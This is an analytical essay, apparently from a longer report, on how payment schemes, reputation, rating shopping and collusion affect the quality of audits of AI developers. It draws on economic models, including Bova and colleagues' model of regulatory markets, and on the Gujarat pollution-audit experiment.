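In Hart and colleagues' model, the government buys the service and wants it to be good. They do not analyse the case where the auditee pays the auditor, so what follows is an inference from their model.

If a developer values better detection at a fraction v of its value to the public, the contractor can charge the developer only for v × β(i), and it innovates until (v/2)β′ = 1. In the first example, this gives i = v².

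| Value of detection to the buyer, relative to the public (v) | Innovation (i) | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (for example, a government acting for the public) | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 0 or less | 0 | 2.0 |

The public employee's surplus in the same example was 3.2, so the contractor produces less surplus than the employee once v drops below about a third. Changing the buyer from the government to an indifferent developer lowers the surplus by 3.0, compared with 1.8 for replacing the government's contractor with a public employee. That ranking could reverse with other numbers.

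The table also makes the auditee-pays arrangement look better than it is, because it assumes the basic contract stays the same. A government that worries about cost-cutting can specify a minimum number of hours or require the evaluator to keep every transcript. A developer that doesn't care about missed flaws has no reason to insist on such terms, and might prefer a shorter, less intrusive examination.

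Developers probably value detection more for some flaws than for others. A developer wants to know before release if its model deletes customers' files, so v may be close to 1 for that kind of flaw. It has less reason to pay an evaluator to find a danger that would mostly affect outsiders, especially if finding it would delay a release. It may also want thorough tests for its own use and a reassuring report for everyone else. The same evaluator could then do excellent confidential work and weak public work for the same client.

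### Reputation and the number of clients

The standard defence of auditors who are paid by the companies they check is that leniency would ruin them. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) develops this argument for accounting firms. An auditor earns more from an existing client than from a new one, because the start-up work is done and switching auditors is expensive. The client can therefore press the auditor by threatening to leave. But an auditor who gives in risks losing the profits from its other clients if the leniency comes to light. A large firm with many clients has more of these profits to lose and depends less on any one client, so DeAngelo expects it to be more independent.

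An auditor with more clients has a stronger financial reason to resist pressure from any one of them. Suppose that an auditor has n equally profitable clients and that one threatens to leave unless the auditor softens a report. If the auditor refuses, it loses 1/n of its profits. If it gives in, there is a probability q that the truth comes out and it loses all of them. Refusing is therefore more profitable if q is greater than 1/n. An accounting firm with 200 clients profits more by refusing even if the chance of exposure is only 1%. An evaluator that works for five developers profits more by refusing only if the chance is above 20%, or above 50% when the developer applying the pressure supplies half of its profits.

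Delayed exposure weakens the deterrent further. If exposure comes five years later and the auditor discounts future profits by 10% a year, each dollar at risk is worth about 62 cents today. The threshold for the evaluator with five clients then rises from 20% to about 32%. The managers who softened the report may also have left by then.

A small market may be less dangerous than this suggests. A developer's threat to leave is credible only if it can go elsewhere, and few organisations can test frontier models well. If customers or the law required a credible evaluation, a good evaluator could ignore the threat. The market for evaluations is also young, and an evaluator that expects its business to grow tenfold has much more to lose than its current profits.

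A more basic problem is that the other clients might not leave. An honest company has reason to drop a discredited accounting firm, because investors may stop believing the company's accounts. Developers would drop a discredited evaluator only if customers, insurers or regulators cared who had signed the report. If developers needed a report only to satisfy a formal requirement, a reputation for leniency might bring the evaluator new business. Reputation would also deter cheating less if many new evaluators entered the market and competed on price, because each would have smaller profits to protect.

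The number of clients also affects an evaluator's incentive to improve. *Fixed Costs, Audit Production, and Audit Markets* analyses investments that an auditor shares across all its clients, so the best level of investment depends partly on how many clients it has. Suppose a new tool costs $2 million and makes each evaluation worth $100,000 more to the buyer. If the evaluator can capture half of that value, it needs 40 evaluations to break even, and the tool may become outdated first. A private evaluator with two or three clients might never do that many. A government institute with access to every major developer could spread the cost over more evaluations, as could a private firm that dominated the market. Dividing the same work among many small evaluators would make such investments harder to justify.

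### Shopping for a favourable auditor

An auditor can also lose business before publishing anything, if companies can see a draft verdict and go to another auditor. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this problem for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default. The agency posts a fee, receives a private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and then proposes a rating. The issuer, the company selling the investment, pays only if it publishes the rating. Issuers don't buy bad ratings, so the agency earns the fee only by proposing a good one.

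Suppose the agency's signal is correct with probability a, a bad investment defaults with probability p, and the agency loses future profits worth R if investors discover a lie. An agency that sees a bad signal and reports a good one expects to lose a × p × R, so it inflates the rating if the fee is larger than this. If a is 0.9, p is 0.3 and R is $10 million, the expected loss is $2.7 million, and the agency will be honest for any smaller fee. But if a flawed product has only a 2% chance of failing visibly, the expected loss is $180,000, which a fairly ordinary fee could exceed.

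This model is worrying for AI evaluation because failures are rare. Bolton and colleagues also assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they acknowledge is somewhat extreme. After an AI model causes harm, its evaluator can often claim to have searched properly and found nothing. On the other hand, an AI evaluator may receive its fee whatever it reports, in which case the temptation to lie comes from wanting the developer's next contract.

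In the model, agencies profit from inflating ratings because some investors trust ratings without considering the agency's motives, though more sophisticated investors allow for the conflict of interest. Inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting and when failures are less likely, so Bolton and colleagues expect it during booms. They also find that agencies are more inclined to inflate ratings for issuers who bring repeat business or large issues. In a market with a handful of developers, almost every client would be of this kind.

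A two-period version of the model shows where the reputation cost comes from. An agency is honest in the first period only if it cares more about future profits than about present ones. In the second period it has no future profits to protect, so it always inflates its ratings. This result is extreme partly because the final period is known. Still, an evaluator at the start of a growing market has a strong reason to build a good name, so its honesty now is weak evidence of how it would behave once growth slowed.

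Even honest auditors can produce misleading results if companies choose which reports to publish. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of mistakenly clearing a flawed product, and their mistakes are independent. A company that asks one auditor gets a clean report 10% of the time. A company that can quietly ask five has a 41% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), even if no one lies. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Rating-Shopping*, argue that complexity makes this worse, because issuers who shop for ratings prefer complex assets, which give them a wider range of ratings to choose from. AI models are complex and their evaluators have few settled methods, so honest evaluators could easily disagree. A developer might also choose among tests or versions of a model, not just among evaluators.

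The problem remains even when readers are sophisticated. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume that investors are fully rational. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, since silence would look like bad news. But when contacts between issuers and agencies are secret, investors can't tell whether an issuer is withholding a rating. Although they lower their valuations to correct for the average bias, the published ratings are still less informative and lead to worse investment decisions. AI developers often give outside evaluators access through private contracts, so the public may likewise be unable to tell whether a developer is withholding an evaluation. A public register of evaluations, with each entry made before testing begins, would reduce this uncertainty.

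Competition between rating agencies can therefore do harm. Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies serve the market less well than one, because the issuer has more chances to mislead trusting investors. Two truthful agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. If every issuer had to buy a rating from both agencies, regardless of the verdict, agencies would not inflate their ratings and issuers would not shop for favorable ones. Two independent evaluations can be valuable, but only if the developer can't discard one of them.

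Bolton and colleagues also consider making issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating. This removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, though issuers could still hide bad ones unless the law required disclosure. But an agency paid in advance has no financial reason to invest in accuracy, because nobody can specify its accuracy in a contract. In the model, it would base its ratings on a signal no better than a coin toss, and issuers would foresee this and not hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators also oversee the agencies' methods. Similarly, a payment scheme for AI evaluators can make them report their findings honestly without making them search thoroughly.

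### Collusion between auditor and auditee

The theory of collusion applies to both salaried and contracted examiners. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a chain of three parties: a principal, a supervisor who gathers information, and an agent who does the work. In one example, a factory engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the owner. If the owner could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner would pay the engineer a fixed sum, and the engineer would have no reason to lie.

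But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, and the owner sees only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless no matter how the owner designs the contracts, because the engineer and the worker agree on the report that brings them the most money and split the proceeds. Tirole stresses that this is an extreme case. If the owner can also observe some outcome that reflects the true quality, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to that outcome and make supervision useful again.

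The rewards can take forms other than money. Tirole's examples include defence contractors who give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, or take the blame for officials' failures. Such favours are hard to prove, since a contractor can always say it hired the official for their talent. An AI developer can offer them to a salaried examiner too, but it can also reward an auditor it pays by giving that auditor the next contract, which is legal and needs no concealment.

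Tirole also explains why a supervisor tends to collude with the agent and not with the principal. The agent, unlike the principal, knows enough about what the supervisor saw to tell whether the supervisor kept their side of the bargain. A developer that hosts the evaluator's tests may be able to see which prompts the evaluator tried and how the model responded, while the public sees only the final report.

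Long relationships make these informal bargains easier to sustain. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations rotate supervisors and hire outside consultants for short assignments. In AI evaluation, however, rotation can lose useful knowledge. An evaluator who has tested six generations of a developer's models will know where the weaknesses tend to be, while a newcomer would have to learn this. Rotating individuals within an institute or a firm might preserve more of that knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

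Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort point out in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* that if the supervisor did not mind risk, the principal could remove any reason to misreport by letting the supervisor take all the profits and losses. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it had to compensate the public for every failure it missed. But evaluators do mind risk, and none could pay for a catastrophe.

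Heavier penalties for the developer can make collusion with its auditor more expensive to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that raising the punishment a manager faces also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. The paper compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are costly but never collude, and finds that the best contract may include random external audits.

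The more a developer would lose from a reported flaw, the more evaluations must be repeated to deter bribery. Suppose, hypothetically, that reporting a flaw would cost the developer $10 million in delays. An outside examiner repeats a fraction x of all evaluations and always finds the flaw if the first evaluator hid it. The developer then bears the delay anyway, and the first evaluator loses business worth $40 million. On average, hiding the flaw saves the developer $10 million × (1 − x) and costs the evaluator $40 million × x, so no bribe can satisfy both if x is above 20%. If the delay would cost $1 billion instead, x has to exceed 96%, because the evaluator's possible loss is small compared with the developer's. A separate $1 billion penalty on the developer for collusion would lower that threshold to 49%.

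Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest. In practice, a government institute could fill that role by repeating a random sample of a private evaluator's work, or a private evaluator could repeat a sample of the institute's. The theory depends on the second examiner having no continuing relationship with the developer and nothing to gain from agreeing with the first.

A back-check of reported results can miss an agreement not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes collusion to misrepresent what the supervisor found from collusion in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An evaluator and a developer could collude in the second way by agreeing on a narrow scope, a short period of access or a weak scaffold. Every statement in the report would then be true, and repeating the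 tests would give the same results. To detect the problem, a second examiner would have to choose its own tests and have enough access to run them.

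## A model of AI auditors under three payment schemes

If a developer has little reason to pay for a thorough audit, a government could pay the private auditor instead. But the government may not be able to tell a good auditor from a bad one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to work out which kinds of payment would still lead auditors to invest in quality. In this kind of theory, people try things out and copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating their best choice in advance.

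The preprint models regulatory markets, a proposal whose latest version is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Governments would set safety targets and require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators to show that the companies meet those targets. The idea is similar to that of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers. In the journal version, Bova et al. (2024) call the private regulators "auditors".

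### The race between companies

The model builds on the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two companies race to develop a new AI capability, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. A safe company needs W rounds of work. An unsafe one skips precautions and works s times as fast, but it has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The chance of no disaster is p = 1 − p_r.

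If the prize is large enough, everything else the companies earn or spend hardly matters. When both companies are safe, each wins half the time and earns B/2W per round on average. When both are unsafe, they finish sooner but keep their winnings only with probability p, so each earns psB/2W. Both are therefore better off with safety if ps < 1, which means

p < 1/s

Whether companies will choose safety is another matter. Consider a company that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. If it is safe, it wins half its races against safe rivals and none against unsafe ones. If it is unsafe, it beats every safe rival and half of the unsafe ones, unless disaster strikes. Adding up the two cases gives B/2W for the safe company and p(sB/W + sB/2W), or 3psB/2W, for the unsafe one. Safety spreads only if

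p < 1/(3s)

Suppose that skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Companies are then collectively better off taking precautions if the risk of disaster is above 33%, but competition leads them to do so only if it is above 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. An auditor is most useful there, because precautions would be better for society but competition leads companies to skip them.

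Bova and colleagues print both inequalities the wrong way round, as p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s), in both the preprint and the journal version. As printed, they imply that safety becomes more attractive as disaster becomes less likely. Han and colleagues give the correct conditions, p_r > 1 − 1/s and p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). The mistake probably didn't affect the simulations, since Bova and colleagues correctly place their main example, with a 60% risk and s = 1.5, in the dilemma zone.

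In the basic model, society's welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs, so a disaster counts only as a loss to the company that causes it. Risk-taking therefore looks much better than it would if the model included harm to the public, which Bova and colleagues add only in an extension.

A high-quality auditor can change what companies choose. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, while a low-quality auditor catches none. The table shows what a company earns on average if it meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often, with B/W at 100 and safety costing 1 per round.

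| | Under a low-quality auditor | Under a high-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 24 | 44 |
| Unsafe company | 45 | 35 |

(These figures restore a factor s that seems to be missing from one entry of the published payoff table. The ranking is the same with or without it.) Companies do better by being unsafe when the auditor is low-quality and safe when the auditor is high-quality. The model therefore allows three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and safe only under a high-quality auditor.

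### Three ways to pay an auditor

Auditors choose their quality first. High quality means investing in better tools and staff, which leaves an auditor with a net profit of −1 before any government payment, compared with 0 for a low-quality auditor. This one choice covers both thoroughness and improvement, so the model leaves out auditors who buy good tools but use them carelessly. Companies see the auditor's quality before deciding how to behave, but the government doesn't see it.

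The government has a budget of g = 1.2 for each company audited, which it could spend in three ways. It could pay every auditor a flat 1.2. It could pay 1.2 only when an auditor catches an unsafe company (called a bounty incentive in the preprint and an adversarial one in the journal version). Or it could pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any auditor who turns out to have missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The next table gives the auditor's payoff under each scheme, with the high-quality auditor first and the low-quality auditor second.

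| How companies behave | Flat payment | Bounty | Vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under high quality | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |

The first row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the auditor. With a flat payment, the high-quality auditor earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and the low-quality auditor keeps the full 1.2, so neither auditor has a reason to invest in quality. With a bounty, the high-quality auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover the cost of its tools. The low-quality auditor also catches nobody, but it has no costs. Only the vigilant payment makes high quality worthwhile. The high-quality auditor keeps its 1.2 because there was nothing to miss, while the low-quality auditor loses the payment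 because it failed to notice that companies were unsafe.

The same reasoning shows how large a vigilant payment has to be. Let r_h and r_l be the profits of high- and low-quality auditors before the payment, and p_l the low-quality auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. Against companies that respond to quality, a high-quality auditor earns r_h + g. A low-quality auditor earns r_l + g × p_l², since it keeps the payment only if it misses nothing. (The square is presumably there because each race has two companies and the auditor must catch both.) High quality pays better if

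r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With the paper's values, g has to be greater than 1. If low-quality auditors caught half of unsafe companies, they would keep the money more often, so g would have to exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The high-quality auditor's own detection rate doesn't appear in this condition, though it has to be high enough to deter companies. Vigilant payment can therefore lift auditors to that level, but it gives them no reason to improve further. When models change quickly, that level may keep rising, and auditors would then have to keep investing to stay there.

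### What the simulations found

Bova and colleagues simulated populations of 50 auditors and 50 companies. Each compared itself with randomly chosen peers and was more likely to copy those doing much better. Occasionally one tried a new strategy at random. The results show how much of the time each combination of behaviours prevailed in the long run.

With bounties, no auditors invested in quality in the dilemma zone, and companies behaved as they would have without any auditors. A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of high quality even if every company is unsafe, because a 60% chance of earning it is worth only 0.72. But Bova and colleagues argue that spending more on bounties would not reduce risk, because companies would behave well as soon as auditors became good enough to catch them, and auditors would then stop earning bounties. When the schemes were combined, bounties completely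 destabilised the system if they made up 20% of the payments, although it survived at 10%.

They also warn that bounties give auditors a reason to invent or exaggerate unsafe behaviour, and that a reputation system could have the same effect if it rewarded auditors mainly for what they caught. Software companies' bug bounties differ in that a company offers them voluntarily and usually suffers no penalty when someone finds a fault.

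With vigilant payments, many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone became high-quality, and unsafe behaviour became less common. After a long period of good auditing, however, companies sometimes drifted into being safe regardless of who audited them. A low-quality auditor then earned 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so auditors stopped investing and unsafe behaviour returned.

Vigilant payments also did little to get auditing started when every company was unsafe. A high-quality auditor would often miss something and lose its payment, but still have to pay for its tools. A much larger payment solves this problem. By the published formula, the payment must exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8, but Bova and colleagues report that auditors already preferred high quality at 2. The difference may come from an error in the formula or the simulation.

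With about 10 companies in the model instead of 50, chance played a larger part in what companies did, and vigilant payments became less effective. This is a concern for frontier AI, which has even fewer leading developers. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model doesn't include auditors competing for clients.

### Too much regulation

When the risk of disaster is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time, the companies in the model are better off being unsafe. Bova and colleagues call it overregulation when auditors slow them down anyway. Vigilant payments caused a little overregulation outside the dilemma zone because a few auditors remained high-quality there, and larger payments caused more.

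A higher detection rate can also be harmful in the model. A rate of around 60% came closest to making companies act safely only when doing so raised their combined payoffs, while a much higher rate also deterred risk-taking that would have raised those payoffs. Bova and colleagues give a purely illustrative example about large language models, with a risk of disaster around 50% and a speed advantage around 4. Safety is then preferable only if the risk is above 1 − 1/4 = 75%, so auditing would mostly be overregulation.

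The conclusion that companies should accept a 50% chance of disaster depends on leaving out harm to everyone else. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, auditing improved welfare much more often. If the harm was large enough, overregulation stopped being an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates became justifiable. The model therefore gives little reason to worry about overregulating dangers that fall mainly on the public, such as an AI model that helps people make biological weapons.

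### The comparison with a government regulator

Bova and colleagues also compare vigilant payments with a government that regulates AI companies directly and has the same 60% detection rate as the best private auditors. The government does better in the dilemma zone, where it makes every company safe because, unlike private auditors, it never returns to low quality. But it also punishes unsafe companies where the risk is worth taking. Bova and colleagues describe the result as a massive loss in welfare from overregulation.

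The paper concludes that the private market handles uncertainty much better because it can fail. If auditors can't deter companies or catch them all, they lose their payments and stop investing. In the basic model, the market fails mostly where auditing isn't needed.

This comparison doesn't test whether salaried examiners would work hard, because Bova and colleagues assume that the government "always aims for high-quality". They derive only the private auditor's quality from costs and payments. If they had treated the government examiner the same way, with a fixed salary and a personal cost of 1 for doing the job well, the examiner would have chosen low quality, just as private auditors do under a flat payment. If the examiner also got personal satisfaction from good work, as in Besley and Ghatak's theory of motivated staff, the examiner would choose high quality only if that satisfaction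 was worth more than 1. Whether it is depends on how real officials behave, which the model can't establish.

The overregulation result depends more on how the government enforces its rules than on who employs the examiner. In the model, the government slows every unsafe company it catches. An institute that only reported its findings could let ministers decide whether the risk was worth taking, and they might do nothing about small risks. A private auditor with orders to slow every unsafe company would cause the same losses if it always remained high-quality.

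The private market's ability to fail is also less of an advantage once a disaster can harm outsiders. Auditors stop investing when companies are too hard to deter, and companies are hardest to deter when speed is very profitable and a disaster is unlikely to hurt them. If the disaster would mainly hurt other people, auditors would stop investing when the public badly needed them.

### Someone has to find the misses

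To take back a vigilant payment, the government has to find out that an auditor missed something. In the model it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability d. A low-quality auditor that never catches anyone then expects to keep g(1 − d), while a high-quality auditor still earns g − 1. High quality is worthwhile only if

g > 1/d

With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover at least 83% of misses. If it discovered 10%, the payment would have to be more than ten times the cost of high quality. Bova and colleagues suggest monitoring AI incidents, but by the time a missed danger causes an incident, the auditor may have spent the money or closed.

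The government could also order back-checks, which experimenters have tried in other industries. If it repeated a third of all audits and detected 60% of what the first auditor had missed, d would be 20% and the payment would have to exceed 5. Adding a fine F for missing something, on top of the lost payment, would reduce that amount. The condition becomes d(g + F) > 1, so a payment of 1.2 would be enough if F was more than 3.8.

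Bova and colleagues tested a related penalty for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster. A high enough penalty eliminated low-quality auditing except where risks were very low. But they caution that good auditors may leave the market if they could face large fines for honest mistakes. Even without fines, a business that could lose much of its income over one missed flaw might not attract many founders or investors.

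Under a vigilant scheme, the government still needs its own expertise, because the people doing the back-checks must be able to find flaws that a private auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept this, describing private auditing and government regulation as complements. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do some of this work, since it would also investigate audit failures and could fine auditors. Its staff would need only enough time and computing power to check a sample. But they would need their own incentive to look hard, especially if finding a missed flaw would embarrass the government that had licensed the auditor.

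### Later models

The case against bounties depends heavily on the assumption that companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model has three groups: users who decide whether to adopt AI systems, companies that build them safely or unsafely, and regulators who either enforce the rules or cut corners. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI. Without any further reward, regulators always do better by cutting corners, however severe the penalties for unsafe companies.

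A bounty can help in this version. Let x be the share of users who adopt AI, y the share of companies that are safe, c the cost of effective regulation, and b the bounty after deducting the cost of punishing a company. Effective regulation pays if

x(1 − y)b > c

If everyone adopts AI, with c = 1 and b = 4, regulators gain from doing their job as long as more than a quarter of companies are unsafe. Companies can't escape by watching the regulator, so the bounty improves their behaviour. But it can't sustain complete safety, because regulators no longer gain from doing their job when too few companies are unsafe.

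This is close to the inspection game, an older model of police and offenders. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies that game to the oversight of AI. In equilibrium, heavier penalties for offenders lead inspectors to check less often, and how often offenders behave well depends only on the inspectors' own costs and rewards. If penalties for AI developers rose but auditors' pay stayed the same, developers might behave no more safely than before.

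Alalawi and colleagues find that a second remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding even if every company is safe. This works much like a vigilant payment if effective regulation is not too expensive. It also has the same weakness, because someone has to find out which regulators are cutting corners before users can avoid them.

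*Trust or Check?* (2026) gives more of this work to users, who can monitor AI systems themselves or trust them. It finds that users should never trust companies completely, because companies would then shift more and more risk onto users. Ordinary users can notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't test whether a frontier model would help someone attack a power grid, so they could do only part of an auditor's work.

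Other recent models leave the public examiner's motivation unexplained. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, studies whether users will switch to a more cautious AI system, and keeps the regulator and the auditing method fixed. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) examines audits of whether companies have removed people's data from their models. Its auditor chooses how intensively to check, and values both companies' compliance and the fines it collects, minus the cost of checking. An official on a flat salary may not share those aims, and would usually keep none of the fines.

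## Experiments on auditors, inspectors and officials

Experimenters can measure how strongly examiners respond to incentives, which theory alone can't establish, by changing the rules for a randomly chosen group and keeping them the same for the rest. Nobody appears to have done this with evaluators of AI models. The closest experiment concerns factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the private auditors who examined them. Researchers had a second team repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

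### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have a private audit every year, because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme included several safeguards against auditors becoming too close to their clients. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

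These rules did not produce reliable audits, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) document in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but the court refused.

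Duflo and colleagues designed a different system with the regulator and tested it on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
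- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

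Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. This let the researchers see how accurate auditors were when they expected nobody to check.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

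The back-checks did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the auditors' readings were honest and plants had cleaned up only as much as they had to, or the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor trying only to flatter clients would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so it seems more likely that the auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

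The next table covers all the main pollutants. Its figures for the new system combine several of the study's estimates and are approximate.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average error in auditors' readings, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

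If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, about a third of passes were false under the old system (29/85) and roughly 8% under the new one (5/67). Some false passes remained. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. So neither better firms joining the new system nor firms becoming more careful because they knew researchers were studying them can explain the result. Most of these firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to.

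When the comparison within firms also accounts for the back-checks, the estimated improvement falls from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations, and chance could explain it (p = 0.12). The data are also incomplete, since about 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, the results for passes and failures changed little, but the estimates of the size of auditors' errors became less precise.

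Even accurate readings may have understated plants' usual pollution, because plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters or run the boiler more gently that day. The new system made auditors' reports more accurate but did not stop plants from preparing for the visit.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured pollution at 408 of the plants, whether or not they had filed reports. On average, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the overall effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

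The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but did not necessarily meet the limit. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

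Better audits of AI models would likewise help only if somebody acted on them. If a government responded only to extreme findings, even accurate reports would give developers little reason to fix moderate dangers.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the cost figure leaves out much of what plants spent on reducing emissions.

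### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant under the new system received all three. Duflo and colleagues argue persuasively that each depends on the others, though the experiment did not test this. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checked, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or return part of the fee to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

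The accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. The jump suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting pollution before the bonus. But this is a comparison over time, so something else that changed at those plants at the same time might explain the jump.

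Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also work by themselves. Near the end of the experiment, firms that had recently undergone a back-check reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where they previously had no reason to expect one.

The size of the bonus suggests that it was a stronger incentive to report readings truthfully than to do the fieldwork. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the fieldwork cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it. An auditor who did the work and earned the top rate would have kept 52,500 − 26,000 = 26,500 rupees, while one who invented every reading and received the lowest rate would have kept 35,000. Inventing the readings was still more profitable, so auditors who did the work were probably also worried about losing future assignments or their certificates, or cared about doing the job properly. For an auditor who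 had already taken the samples, however, reporting them truthfully cost nothing and could raise the fee by half.

Private auditors did not avoid the stricter system. In both years, more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. But the only penalties written into the scheme were the lower rates of pay in the second year, so the experiment did not test whether large fines would drive good auditors away.

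In this experiment, thoroughness meant taking every sample and reporting it. Better methods played no part, because the auditors and the colleges used the same technology and standard procedures. An accuracy bonus of this kind could even discourage better methods, because an auditor who bought a more sensitive instrument than the colleges had would look inaccurate whenever it detected pollution that they missed. A bonus for AI evaluators would have the same fault if it rewarded agreement with the back-checker. It would be safer to ask the back-checker to reproduce the evaluator's findings, and to penalise only findings that nobody could reproduce and dangers that only the back-checker found.

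The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The results persuaded the regulator to adopt random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. 3ie's summary of the new rules does not mention central payment or the accuracy bonus. If plants still pay their assigned auditors directly, they may be able to pressure them by delaying payment or offering something extra.

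### Who hires the auditor, and whose side the auditor takes

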